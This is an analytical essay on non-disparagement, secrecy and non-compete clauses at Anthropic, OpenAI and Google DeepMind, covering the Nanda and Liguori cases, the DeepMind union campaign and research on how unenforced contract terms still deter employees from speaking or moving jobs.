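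Most of the trouble came from a remark in brackets, where McCandlish regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Habryka said this looked like a straightforward lie, since the agreements he knew of had clearly forbidden people to reveal it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models and had left Anthropic in 2022, wrote that his own agreement had been "very explicit". He later published the wording, which required both sides to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement".

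Anthropic then said it was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and that everyone could now speak regardless of any earlier duty of secrecy. This was a grudging admission. McCandlish's first statement may still have been literally true, if some agreements were unclear and others explicit, but it left out the explicit agreements, the ones Habryka had complained about.

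Nanda suggested, more charitably, that McCandlish might not have known about Nanda's agreement. That would clear McCandlish of lying but reflect badly on the company's controls. McCandlish was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who by default received staff reports of breaches of Anthropic's safety policy, and the company said it had already been reviewing its standard agreements for a month.

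Anthropic can also be criticised for removing the clause from its template before releasing people who had already signed. Changing a template helps people who leave in future and needs no announcement, but past signers had to be told they were free. Nanda, for one, was released only because he asked, after Habryka's claim. In the company's favour, legal reviews take time, and it started this one on 1 June, before Habryka's claim. That was nine days after OpenAI's memo releasing its own former staff, so OpenAI's embarrassment probably prompted the review.

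### Nanda's bargain

Nanda's account shows how someone can sign away the right to criticise a lab without anyone threatening him. He had worked at Anthropic for six months, had no equity to lose, and received a cash payment. Anthropic recommended an independent lawyer and paid the fees, and was willing to pay for one he chose himself. The lawyer negotiated some changes, but Nanda did not contest the secret non-disparagement clause. He wrote in 2024 that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the agreement.

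Anthropic paid for Nanda's lawyer, which he thought was generous and unusual, though it may have been less unusual than he supposed. His agreement cites British employment law, and employees in Britain can generally sign away statutory employment claims in a private settlement only after taking independent advice, which employers often pay for. The lawyer's role was to look after Nanda, and nobody in the negotiation represented the people who might later have wanted to hear his opinion of Anthropic.

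Once he was free to speak, he had little to say against the company. He described himself as broadly a fan, had recommended that several friends take safety jobs there, and said he would seriously consider going back. His main worry was that Anthropic might be too willing to push the limits of what AI can do, which would intensify the race between labs.

That criticism is mild, but it concerns safety, and for two years he could not have published it without risk. The clause also made his praise less informative. A friend who heard Nanda recommend a job at Anthropic could not have known that he had promised not to disparage the company or mention that promise. He seems to have been sincere, but a former employee with serious doubts might have sounded much the same.

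### The defence from market practice

Anthropic may have just used common terms. A participant in the 2024 discussion who had a start-up reported receiving two severance letter templates, one from the HR arm of a leading Silicon Valley investor and one from a leading law firm. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement's terms confidential. So did the first three search results for "severance agreement template".

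The same person asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, how common the clauses were. It estimated that 70–80% of start-ups would have the first and 80–90% the second. Those figures are a chatbot's guess, not survey data, and templates show only what lawyers supply, not what employees sign. But all five templates had both clauses, which is decent evidence that a lawyer with no special instructions would include them.

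The law firm's wording allows a closer comparison with what Nanda signed.

| | Nanda's agreement (2022) | Law-firm template |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises not to disparage | Both sides | The employee |
| Forbidden remarks | "Disparaging or untrue" remarks, whoever hears them | False, disparaging or derogatory statements to listed groups, including the media, industry groups, staff and clients |
| What must stay secret | The agreement's terms and existence, and the events that led to the departure | The agreement's terms and the negotiations over it |
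| Exceptions | For the ban on disparagement: whistleblowing protected by British law, reports of crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities, and taking part in investigations | For the secrecy clause: disclosures that the law requires or the company approves in writing |

Anthropic's terms were better than the template in some respects. The company bound itself as well as Nanda, and it spelled out his right to go to the authorities. Its secrecy terms were worse, because the template does not expressly forbid an employee to admit that an agreement exists. They were also stricter on this point than OpenAI's release, which expressly covered only the terms and the sum. According to Piper's first summary of the OpenAI papers, however, which the programmer Willison (2024) reposted, even acknowledging the NDA was a violation. Comparing a British contract with an American template is imperfect,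 so the difference doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic asked for the stricter wording. Still, market practice is a better defence of the ban on criticism than of the requirement to conceal it.

The person with the templates defended the ban on criticism with the usual argument that a company often can't safely answer a dismissed employee in public. The person also said that keeping the terms secret stops other employees from demanding the same payment when their situations differ.

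These are good reasons for a narrow clause. The wish to control costs justifies hiding the sum, but not hiding the promise to stay silent. The worry about dismissals justifies asking someone not to campaign over their own dismissal. It doesn't justify silencing a former researcher who reads a risk report years later and finds it unconvincing. Another participant suggested a narrower contract, in which the employee would accept money for not complaining about being fired but could tell anyone about the deal and still use public information to criticise the company's later conduct.

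How far market practice excuses Anthropic also depends on how the company responded to any objections. One person in the discussion said they would think less badly of Anthropic if a lawyer had added the clauses to a first draft unprompted and no employee had pushed back, and much worse of it if the leadership had kept a clause that a departing employee wanted removed. Late in 2025, a critic of Anthropic reported that at least one employee had tried to push back on the non-disparagement clause and that the company had refused. The critic did not name the employee or the person who refused, or say when it happened. It matters who refused, because an HR officer declining to depart from the standard form is different from a chief executive insisting on silence. But if the report is accurate, someone at Anthropic had reason to think about the clause and kept it anyway.

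A more basic reply is that a company founded for an unusual purpose should not assume that the usual terms suit it. McCandlish accepted this, writing that "standard corporate best practices won't cut it when the stakes are this high", and pointed to other standard arrangements that Anthropic had already changed for its mission. It had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of Anthropic's directors, in place of ordinary shareholder control, and had added its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to ordinary risk management.

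Those examples help explain the oversight, but they also make it harder to excuse. Founders think about who will control the board, and investors ask them about it, while nobody asks about the severance letter. Yet by mid-2024 Anthropic had known for some time that ordinary corporate forms could conflict with its purpose, and the severance letter directly governed whether former insiders could criticise it. Market practice explains well enough how the clause got into the letter, but it is a poor reason to keep it, because what companies pay for a former employee's silence doesn't reflect how that silence harms everyone else.

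### Release on request

McCandlish's statement allowed everyone who had signed an agreement to say so and to raise safety concerns without asking for permission. Anthropic invited people with other concerns about their agreements to email HR. Nanda asked, and the company released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. He encouraged others to ask too, but said he couldn't guarantee they would all succeed.

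Nanda had also asked McCandlish whether the company would still enforce the old clauses on subjects other than safety. thezvi thought such clauses were reasonably normal for fired employees, as long as the employees could disclose them and safety was exempt, but worried that an angry company might decide a particular criticism "wasn't safety".

Some criticisms fall on the border between finance and safety. If the researcher writes that Anthropic took money from an investor who will press it to launch models faster, she is criticizing it on both grounds. Even if she is confident that a judge would side with her, she might prefer not to risk a court case, and a full release would remove that risk.

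But a former employee can only take up the offer if she knows about it, which in 2024 meant following an argument on an internet forum or knowing someone who did. She then has to write to the company, which alerts it that she may be about to criticise it. If she hopes for a reference or wants to work there again, she may decide that sharing her opinion isn't worth the risk. People with strong objections will probably ask anyway. Those who don't will tend to have moderate doubts, and their views are useful precisely because they have no quarrel with the company.

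OpenAI behaved worse to begin with but did better on this point, emailing releases to many former staff who had not asked for them. Anthropic did better with mutual agreements, at least in the one case that is public. OpenAI left people bound if the company had made the same promise to them, whereas Anthropic released Nanda from a mutual clause and wrote that it would continue to honour its own obligations under such agreements, which shows that a lab can free a former employee to speak while remaining bound to keep quiet about that person.

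### The clean-up since 2024

Anthropic has since put part of McCandlish's promise into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the July 2026 version, any non-disparagement clause the company offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The policy expressly covers concerns raised publicly, whereas McCandlish's promise not to enforce old clauses against people with safety concerns did not mention public criticism. Clauses against other kinds of criticism are still allowed, so someone must still decide what counts as a safety concern.

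The commitment applies to "employees, candidates, or former employees". Nanda's agreement, the only one that is public, called him "the Consultant". Read literally, the commitment would not cover him, though Anthropic might well treat someone like him as an employee for this purpose.

The company's standard form for contractors partly makes up for this. The 2026 version, which Anthropic publishes on its website, has no non-disparagement clause. It still contains some inherited language, including a paragraph stating that the agreement "is the result of negotiations" between the parties and that no ambiguity should count against either of them. Courts often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. Under this paragraph, the contractor agrees to give up that advantage, even though Anthropic wrote the form. Keeping the paragraph is awkward because Anthropic has had to apologise for unclear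 agreements.

The critic who reported the refused objection in late 2025 also accused Anthropic of correcting its severance terms only after public exposure, and of misleading people about them when it did. The accusation concerned the company's conduct in 2024, and the critic did not identify anyone still bound by the old terms. Anthropic has not published how many people signed such clauses or how many it has released from them. Reasonable evidence suggests that it changed its terms for new leavers, but outsiders can't tell whether it reached everyone who had signed the old ones.

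Two resignations in 2026 show that people can leave Anthropic and publicly criticise the AI industry. Mrinank Sharma left its safeguards team in February with a warning that "the world is in peril" (Fortune, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the dangers of AI, in a post that drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left after four months and gave up his equity, none of which would have vested for another two months under an ordinary vesting schedule.

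Neither case is much evidence about the severance terms, because both men resigned and people who resign are seldom offered severance. A better test would be the case of someone who was dismissed by Anthropic, accepted severance, and then published a criticism that the company could plausibly say had nothing to do with safety.

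## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism and its non-compete clauses

Many staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, agreed in their employment contracts not to criticise the company. They made this promise before they started work and received no separate payment for it. It had no end date, so it still bound them after they left. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly asked for silence when an employee was leaving and could at least estimate how much money she might lose by refusing.

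An exit agreement also applies only to people who leave, while a clause in the hiring contract applies to everyone who signed it, and nothing later in the job prompts them to reread it. But DeepMind's staff had one advantage over the employees who left OpenAI, who saw their terms alone and then had to keep them secret. DeepMind's staff already had their contracts and could compare them while they still worked for a company that presumably wanted them to stay.

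### Liguori's resignation

They started comparing contracts because of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in May 2023 to work on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori knew "nothing" at the time about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's 2021 cloud computing contract with Israel. She came to believe that the contract made her employer complicit in Israel's conduct in Gaza. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for classified work, and Liguori left because of that deal. She had given up the right to criticise Google almost three years before the deal was made.

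Liguori first objected internally. She wrote to her team, joined more than 600 colleagues in petitioning Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal, and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also said that when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" on internal channels, the links were removed for breaching a policy on "aggressive language".

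The engineer stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using a combination of sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She formally resigned on 20 October and gave interviews to several outlets, including the BBC. She told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for life and had decided to ignore the restriction, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

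Liguori told Breese she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". An employee thinking of speaking out knows roughly what dismissal would cost her, but she can't easily estimate the cost of a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies, even if she would probably win.

Other people had left DeepMind and warned the public without any reported dispute over their contracts. In September Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AI safety there, wrote on X and LinkedIn that he sincerely thought AI might kill everyone, according to *又一位研究员发布离职警告* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 that drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Nobody has reported what his contract contained. But a warning about AI in general is much less likely to count as disparaging Google than Liguori's remark, in an interview for Ette Media's *Public still unaware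 of Google’s complicity* (2026), that she was "so disgusted by Google". If people read the clause that way, they can still give general warnings, but it discourages them from describing what a particular company did, even though specific criticism is usually more useful to a regulator or a journalist.

An exception for safety concerns, the kind Anthropic adopted, might not have covered Liguori, whose resignation brought the DeepMind clause to light. She objected to military customers, not to a model escaping human control, and some people would call that a safety concern while others would call it politics.

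### From internal discussion to public answer

Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quoted the BBC's report on 22 October. Colleagues in Britain looked up their own contracts, and many found the same restriction. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), dozens of them then joined a discussion on an internal platform, and some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

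The Washington Post made the dispute public on 3 November. Its report drew on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). This evidence is limited, but Google's reply settled the main point, because the company would have no reason to promise not to enforce a clause it had never used. Nobody outside the company knows how many people the clause binds.

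Google's answer had three parts:

- An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.
- A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires, so that the ban ends when the job does.
- Google left the contracts that existing staff had already signed as they were.

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as adding, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

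The practical position depends on when someone was hired and whether she has left.

| | Public criticism while employed | Public criticism after leaving | What she relies on after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Does not arise | Forbidden on paper, but Google says it won't enforce the ban | The executive's assurance |
| Current employee, old contract | Forbidden | Forbidden on paper, but Google says it won't enforce the ban | The executive's assurance |
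| New hire | Apparently still forbidden | Allowed | Her contract |

Both concessions apply only after someone leaves, so a current employee who wants to criticise Google publicly still has to resign first. Most employers expect public loyalty, and Google could reasonably say that researchers should raise safety concerns internally. Liguori's experience is a reason to doubt that internal discussion is always enough. But she wanted to argue about a signed customer contract, and an engineer who reports a fault in a model might be taken more seriously.

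The clause restricts criticism, not the release of secrets, so Google can't defend it as a way to protect its research. A few outlets, including The A.V. Club, mistakenly called it an NDA.

Oversight is no longer a good explanation for why the post-employment ban remains in older contracts. When Google removed the ban from its form for new hires, somebody must have read the clause and decided the company could do without it. Google may have left the older contracts unchanged because amending them is tedious, or because someone wanted to keep the option of using the clause.

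### What an assurance gives and what it leaves out

The employees who spoke to the Post wanted the language removed from every contract, arguing that executives' assurances left them unsure what they could say. One said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Intimidation may not be the reason, since companies often leave unenforceable terms in contracts out of inertia. But someone deciding whether to speak has to rely on the clause without knowing the company's motive.

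An assurance does have some advantages. It took effect immediately and covered people who had already left, including Liguori, who had broken the clause two weeks earlier. Changing current employees' contracts would not have helped her. Former employees also didn't have to ask for it, whereas Anthropic's former employees had to ask for a full release. And because there was no replacement contract, Google could not add other new terms to one.

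But the value of an assurance depends on its wording and on who gave it. Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections leaves DeepMind on an old contract and publishes a critical article in 2031. By then the executive may have left, and Google may have new management that views critics differently. An English court might hold the company to the assurance if she had relied on it, but Google could probably withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. She would also have to prove what the executive said, whereas with an amended contract she could point to the text.

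Another problem is that the executive gave the assurance to current UK staff, although it protects people who have left. Former employees would have had to hear of it from the press or old colleagues. OpenAI's 2024 emails were unevenly worded, but most of the people they released at least had something in writing.

Google has given no public reason for leaving the old contracts unchanged. It may not want to reopen hundreds of individual agreements while unions are trying to organise the same staff. That would be a fair reason not to renegotiate each contract, but Google could more simply sign a deed poll, a formal document that under English law binds the signer towards a whole class of people without their signatures. A deed of about a page could release every past and present employee from the post-employment ban. It would cover as many people as the assurance and be about as reliable as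 an amendment.

The executive's assurance, as press reports describe it, has no exceptions, though Google might prefer to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former employee whom a rival pays to disparage the company. Former employees need to know about any exceptions Google intends. If there are none, the clause has no remaining use against former staff, and Google would lose nothing by deleting it.

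Staff were also unsure whether the law would protect them. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after a person has left a company, but general criticism of the company may not meet the conditions. Jornal 24 Horas reported that researchers still feared Google would sue them. It also noted that few Google representatives had joined the recent calls to slow AI development, which came mostly from people at Anthropic and OpenAI. The clause may partly explain this, though company culture could too. DeepMind's chief did warn in October of serious incidents involving AI agents, but the clause probably restricts him less than it does his staff.

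### The union campaign

On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind's staff for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported the application, citing WIRED. The campaign had begun well before the argument over criticism. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that staff had given Google ten working days to recognise the two unions voluntarily or agree to mediated talks.

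John Chadfield, a Communication Workers Union official, complained that management had handed the unions' request to HR and labour relations staff, who "dealt with it as an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a vote covering 1,200 London employees was approaching.

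The demands in these reports mostly concern military work. Organisers want staff to be able to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, and want Google to restore a commitment it published after staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract. A recognised union could also press Google to remove the criticism clause without exposing any one employee as a likely critic. But under British law, an employer compelled to recognise a union normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore lose the ballot and still decline to discuss the clause. As of early December, it had not announced any change to the old contracts.

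### Non-compete clauses on full pay

DeepMind's UK contracts had drawn complaints before. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the lab used non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff out of rival companies for six to twelve months, depending on their seniority and work. Google kept paying them in full. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) said the restrictions especially affected people working on key projects.

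Being paid during the non-compete period makes it a much gentler restriction than an unpaid ban, and a year's salary for no work would appeal to many people. Former employees objected to the length of the wait. One told reporters that a year is "forever in AI", a remark repeated by TechSpot, and some start-ups would not wait months for a new hire. Another thought that even six months away could significantly reduce a person's ability to contribute, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

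Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft, brought the clauses to public attention by criticising them. He advised unhappy staff to complain to two senior DeepMind figures he considered sympathetic, and urged people to read contracts carefully before signing. The advice was sensible, though he worked for a competitor that stood to gain if DeepMind's researchers could change employers sooner.

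Google defended its non-compete clauses as standard. That is plausible for senior technical staff in Britain, and an employer has a real interest in stopping a rival from hiring someone straight out of its most secret project. But what is standard varies by place. TechSpot noted that some DeepMind employees had considered moving to California, where non-compete clauses are unenforceable. Google is headquartered there and has built much of its business without being able to enforce them locally.

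Press reports use two terms for the arrangement, "non-compete" and "garden leave", and the difference affects the ban on criticism. A non-compete clause ordinarily applies after the job has ended. An employee on garden leave has given notice and stopped working but is still employed and paid. The Tatva, summarising the Business Insider report, described staff who signed non-competes and then went on garden leave for up to twelve months, during which they could not work for Google or anyone else.

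If the researcher resigns in January and spends the year on garden leave, she may legally remain an employee until the following January. Google's assurance covers people who have left, so it might not protect her yet. Even the improved contract for new hires would apparently forbid her to criticise Google, because its ban lasts as long as she is employed. Nobody has reported Google using the two terms together in this way. Google could close the gap by stating that its assurance applies from the last day of work.

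### Which knowledge the clauses slow down

There is a safety argument for the non-compete clauses, although Google's reported defence did not rely on it. An NDA cannot fully contain what a researcher learns at a leading lab, such as which training methods failed and which looked promising, because she may use that knowledge at a rival without consciously disclosing anything. If the knowledge helps people build dangerous systems, delaying her move gives everyone more time to prepare. The delay also means that a skilled researcher spends her garden leave not building AI for any lab.

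The effect of a non-compete clause depends on how fast a departing employee's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose half of what she knows about current methods becomes obsolete every six months. A rival that waits six months to hire her gets half of the knowledge's original value, and one that waits a year gets a quarter. DeepMind keeps using the knowledge in the meantime, so the clause widens its lead without slowing its own work. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what DeepMind does with the lead.

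The same calculation applies to a researcher who wants to test models at an independent evaluator or advise a government. These bodies need people who know how the newest systems work, and after a year's delay they too would get a quarter of what she knew. A lab with weak safety practices would also have to wait for someone who could improve them. Far more leavers probably go to commercial rivals than to evaluators, so overall the clauses may hold back more knowledge that adds risk than knowledge that reduces it. But evaluators and government teams are small, and going without one expert for a year could hurt them more than it would hurt a large company.

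A lab that designed a non-compete clause for safety would base its length on what the employee knows and where she is going. It might impose a full year on someone taking advanced training methods to a rival and no delay on someone leaving to test models for a government. DeepMind's non-compete periods reportedly vary with seniority and type of work, which is at least as consistent with protecting commercial value as with reducing danger.

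Competing companies are the only restricted destination that the published accounts clearly identify. None reports that DeepMind delayed a move to an evaluator, a university or a government body. Chughtai's case suggests that at least some moves to nonprofits go through. By mid-September, soon after he announced his departure, his LinkedIn profile showed him working at BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. But without knowing his contract or his last working day, outsiders can't tell whether Google exempted him, he had no non-compete clause, or he had already waited out the required period.

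Garden leave would be a broader restriction than a non-compete clause, because it would bar an employee from working for anyone else, including a regulator. Google could allow work for public bodies and independent evaluators under both arrangements and still keep its researchers away from competitors for a year.

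## Whether clauses that are never enforced still change behaviour

A clause can affect whether an employee speaks even if the company never enforces it. She decides before the company can react, so her decision depends on what she remembers of her contract and what she thinks might happen to her. OpenAI has said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Google has said it won't enforce its ban on criticism against people who have left. Both statements suggest that an unenforced clause does little harm, which leaves out its effect on the employee's decision.

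Nobody has published a measurement of this at an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from non-compete clauses that courts won't uphold, NDAs that state laws have narrowed, and invalid terms in apartment leases. A court would refuse to apply many of these terms. The labs say they have never gone to court to enforce their clauses, though they might have won. Workers have less to fear from a clause that a court would reject, so if even those clauses change behaviour, clauses that are valid but never enforced probably do too.

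### Non-compete clauses that a court would reject

About 18% of the American labour force works under a non-compete clause, according to Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*. The clauses are also common in states that don't enforce them, such as California. This allowed the same three researchers, in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), to separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the law. They surveyed about 11,500 people and compared those with and without a non-compete in both kinds of state. Whether or not the state enforced the clause, people who had one changed jobs less, and those who did move tended to avoid competitors. People with the clause searched for work as actively as those without it and received as many offers, but they often gave the clause as a reason for turning down offers from competitors.

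An earlier version, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that these employees turned down about 40% of their offers from competitors at least partly because of the clause. Employees who thought their employer would sue and a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the employee of the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning down an offer because of the clause. Employees were no more or less likely to see their non-compete as a barrier in states that enforced non-competes strictly.

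These survey results are associations, and employers who send reminders may also be the ones most likely to sue. The labs can take some comfort from the same data, in which 67% of people who had ever signed a non-compete said that none had ever affected a decision about changing jobs.

A void clause can hold people back because most of them think it is valid. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024), as summarized by the legal review site Jotwell, found that about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes correctly believed the clauses were enforceable, while about 70% of those in states that don't enforce them wrongly believed the same thing. Beliefs hardly varied with the law, so most people seem to assume that whatever they signed is binding.

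In an experiment described in an earlier version of their article, Prescott and Starr (2022) told employees whether their own non-competes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions about taking a new job. Some may have feared the cost of a lawsuit they would win, and others may have felt bound by their promise. In its assurance, Google similarly tells staff that the danger is smaller than the contract suggests. If they respond as these employees did, some will feel free to speak and others will remain cautious.

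### A clause nobody remembers, and then a reminder

A survey can't rule out that cautious people end up in jobs with non-competes, so Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, assigned the clause at random. On behalf of an investment firm, they sent freelance recruiters about 14,000 job offers for a short résumé-screening task. Every contract contained an NDA. One group's contract also had a six-month non-compete on page seven, where the firm had previously put it. Another group saw the non-compete in the first email and on page one, and had to sign it separately. A third group had no non-compete. The firm had agreed never to enforce any of these terms.

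About four weeks after the recruiters finished, a competing firm offered them similar work. About four weeks later, the first firm sent everyone a routine reminder of their obligations, and the competitor then expressed interest again.

Before the reminder, the non-compete had no detectable effect on who worked for the competitor, even when it was on page one. After the reminder, offering the job with a prominent clause cut the number who worked for the competitor by 36%, and offering it with a clause on page seven cut it by 52%. The hidden clause probably had the larger effect because a prominent one puts off people who take it seriously, so those who sign it are mostly people who don't expect the firm to act. Few could have studied the hidden clause, since half of the recruiters who opened that contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page.

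The effect was about the same whether or not the recruiter's home state enforced non-competes. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because every contract specified Florida law, and a Californian who noticed that might have had reason to worry about enforcement.

The result before the reminder partly supports the labs' defence, since a clause that nobody remembers and the company never mentions may have very little effect. But an exit agreement is a reminder, because people read it as they leave. Google's hiring clause may have deterred few people before Sofia Liguori's resignation led staff to look it up, and more afterwards.

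The freelancers did an hour's work for a firm they barely knew, so their situation was very different from that of lab researchers. They also broke their contracts by taking a job rather than by criticising anyone. The experiment can't show what effect an NDA has, because everyone had one. But it is relevant to the safety argument for DeepMind's non-competes. Only 4% of the recruiters who finished the first task passed that firm's résumés to the competitor, and removing the non-compete did not detectably raise that figure. An NDA may therefore be enough to protect documents, though a résumé is much easier to withhold than a training method that a researcher remembers.

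### What employees wrote once the law protected them

The best evidence about criticism itself comes from Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers anonymously. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies more than 3.6 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021. During that time, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. The researchers counted non-disparagement clauses as a kind of broad NDA because employers often combine the two.

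Comparing California's reviews before and after its law would be misleading, because the state adopted other measures against harassment at the same time. So the researchers made three comparisons at once. The ratings in this example are invented, but the shares of workers with NDAs are real.

| Change in average rating, in stars | Finance (70% have NDAs) | Construction (41% have NDAs) | Finance minus construction |
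|---|---|---|---|
| California, after the law | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Texas, same period | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

California's other measures applied to both industries, so subtracting construction from finance removes their common effect. Subtracting the Texas gap removes any nationwide decline in finance workers' satisfaction. The remaining −0.08 stars is the NDA law's effect where 29 percentage points more workers had NDAs.

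The invented numbers match the study's estimate of a 0.27-star fall for an industry where everyone had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. For an industry with average coverage, about 60%, the fall is 0.16 stars, or nearly 5% of the average rating. The method assumes that, without the laws, the gap between high-NDA and low-NDA industries would have changed in the same way in every state. The two groups followed similar paths before the laws. Afterwards, the pandemic may have affected finance and construction differently in California than in Texas, and the method would not remove that effect.

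The other changes are consistent with people having held back. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Reviewers wrote 8% more about the job's drawbacks but no more about its advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose 22%, and reviewers became less likely to conceal details such as their job title. The effects are slightly larger in the published version, with ratings down about 6% and mentions of harassment up 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

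If people held back in anonymous reviews, a former lab employee writing under her own name presumably has more reason to do so. But some employers had tried to enforce these NDAs. More than 100 had sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, though most of the suits failed.

State law made almost no difference to how workers treated non-competes, yet changing the law on NDAs clearly changed what workers wrote. Publicity may explain part of this difference. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to that coverage. The laws also forbade retaliation. A worker who hears on the news that she is allowed to speak, and that her employer can't legally punish her for it, is in a better position than one who would have to look up whether a court would enforce her contract.

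### Who pays for the silence

Sockin and colleagues argued that broad NDAs harm people who never signed them. Job seekers can't tell which employers to avoid, and good employers can't show they are better than bad ones. After the laws passed, average ratings varied more across firms in the same local market, although this result was noisy. As with a lab's exit agreement, the people harmed aren't party to the agreement, and they can't offer to pay for information they don't know exists. Workers also often sign before there is anything to conceal.

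The same reasoning applies to a lab that tests its models carefully. If former employees of every lab keep quiet, customers and regulators have more trouble telling that lab from a careless one, so the careful lab would also benefit if its competitors' staff were free to talk.

Later studies suggest that letting workers speak more freely changes how workplaces are run. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found that US safety inspectors carried out more inspections prompted by whistleblowers in states that had restricted NDAs. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster after such laws. But in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found that start-ups hired fewer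 women and raised less venture capital after such laws, apparently because the firms saw more legal risk. The start-ups also promoted more women.

### Reading the contract after something goes wrong

People rarely read a contract when they sign it, but they may consult it when a problem arises. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) gave tenants in Massachusetts different versions of a lease and asked them to imagine a problem in the apartment that the law required the landlord to pay for. Tenants whose lease wrongly put the cost on them assumed the lease reflected the law, and were about eight times as likely to accept the cost as tenants whose lease contained an enforceable term.

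In a second experiment, the invalid term also made tenants less likely to look up their rights online, and those who did search were still influenced by it. In a third, giving tenants reliable information about their rights reduced the effect considerably. All the scenarios were hypothetical, and a tenant with a real repair bill might try harder.

A former lab employee who has been asked for an interview is in a similar position when she checks her old agreement to see what she may say. The agreement doesn't include a general promise that an executive made two years earlier. The more broadly a clause is worded, the more of her rights it appears to take away.

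Invalid lease terms are common, and templates help spread them. Furth-Matzkin had earlier found at least one invalid term in 73% of 70 sampled leases. A study of 170,000 Philadelphia leases attributed much of the growth in such terms to landlords' use of shared forms, according to Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021). Some of those forms came from non-profit landlord associations, and landlords could later get them online for a small fee.

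### From recruiters and tenants to lab staff

To conclude from these studies that unenforced clauses keep safety information from the public, one has to accept four things about labs:

1. Staff know about the clause when they are deciding whether to speak.
2. They think it could hurt them, although the company has never used it.
3. Some of them therefore stay silent.
4. They would have said something useful that nobody else says.

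Not all staff know their terms. Someone who signed an exit agreement last month surely does, but many of DeepMind's staff apparently didn't know theirs until October 2026. Evidence on whether staff know their wider rights comes mainly from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that supports people who report problems at AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former staff and contractors at the leading labs. A large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. According to a former insider, managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

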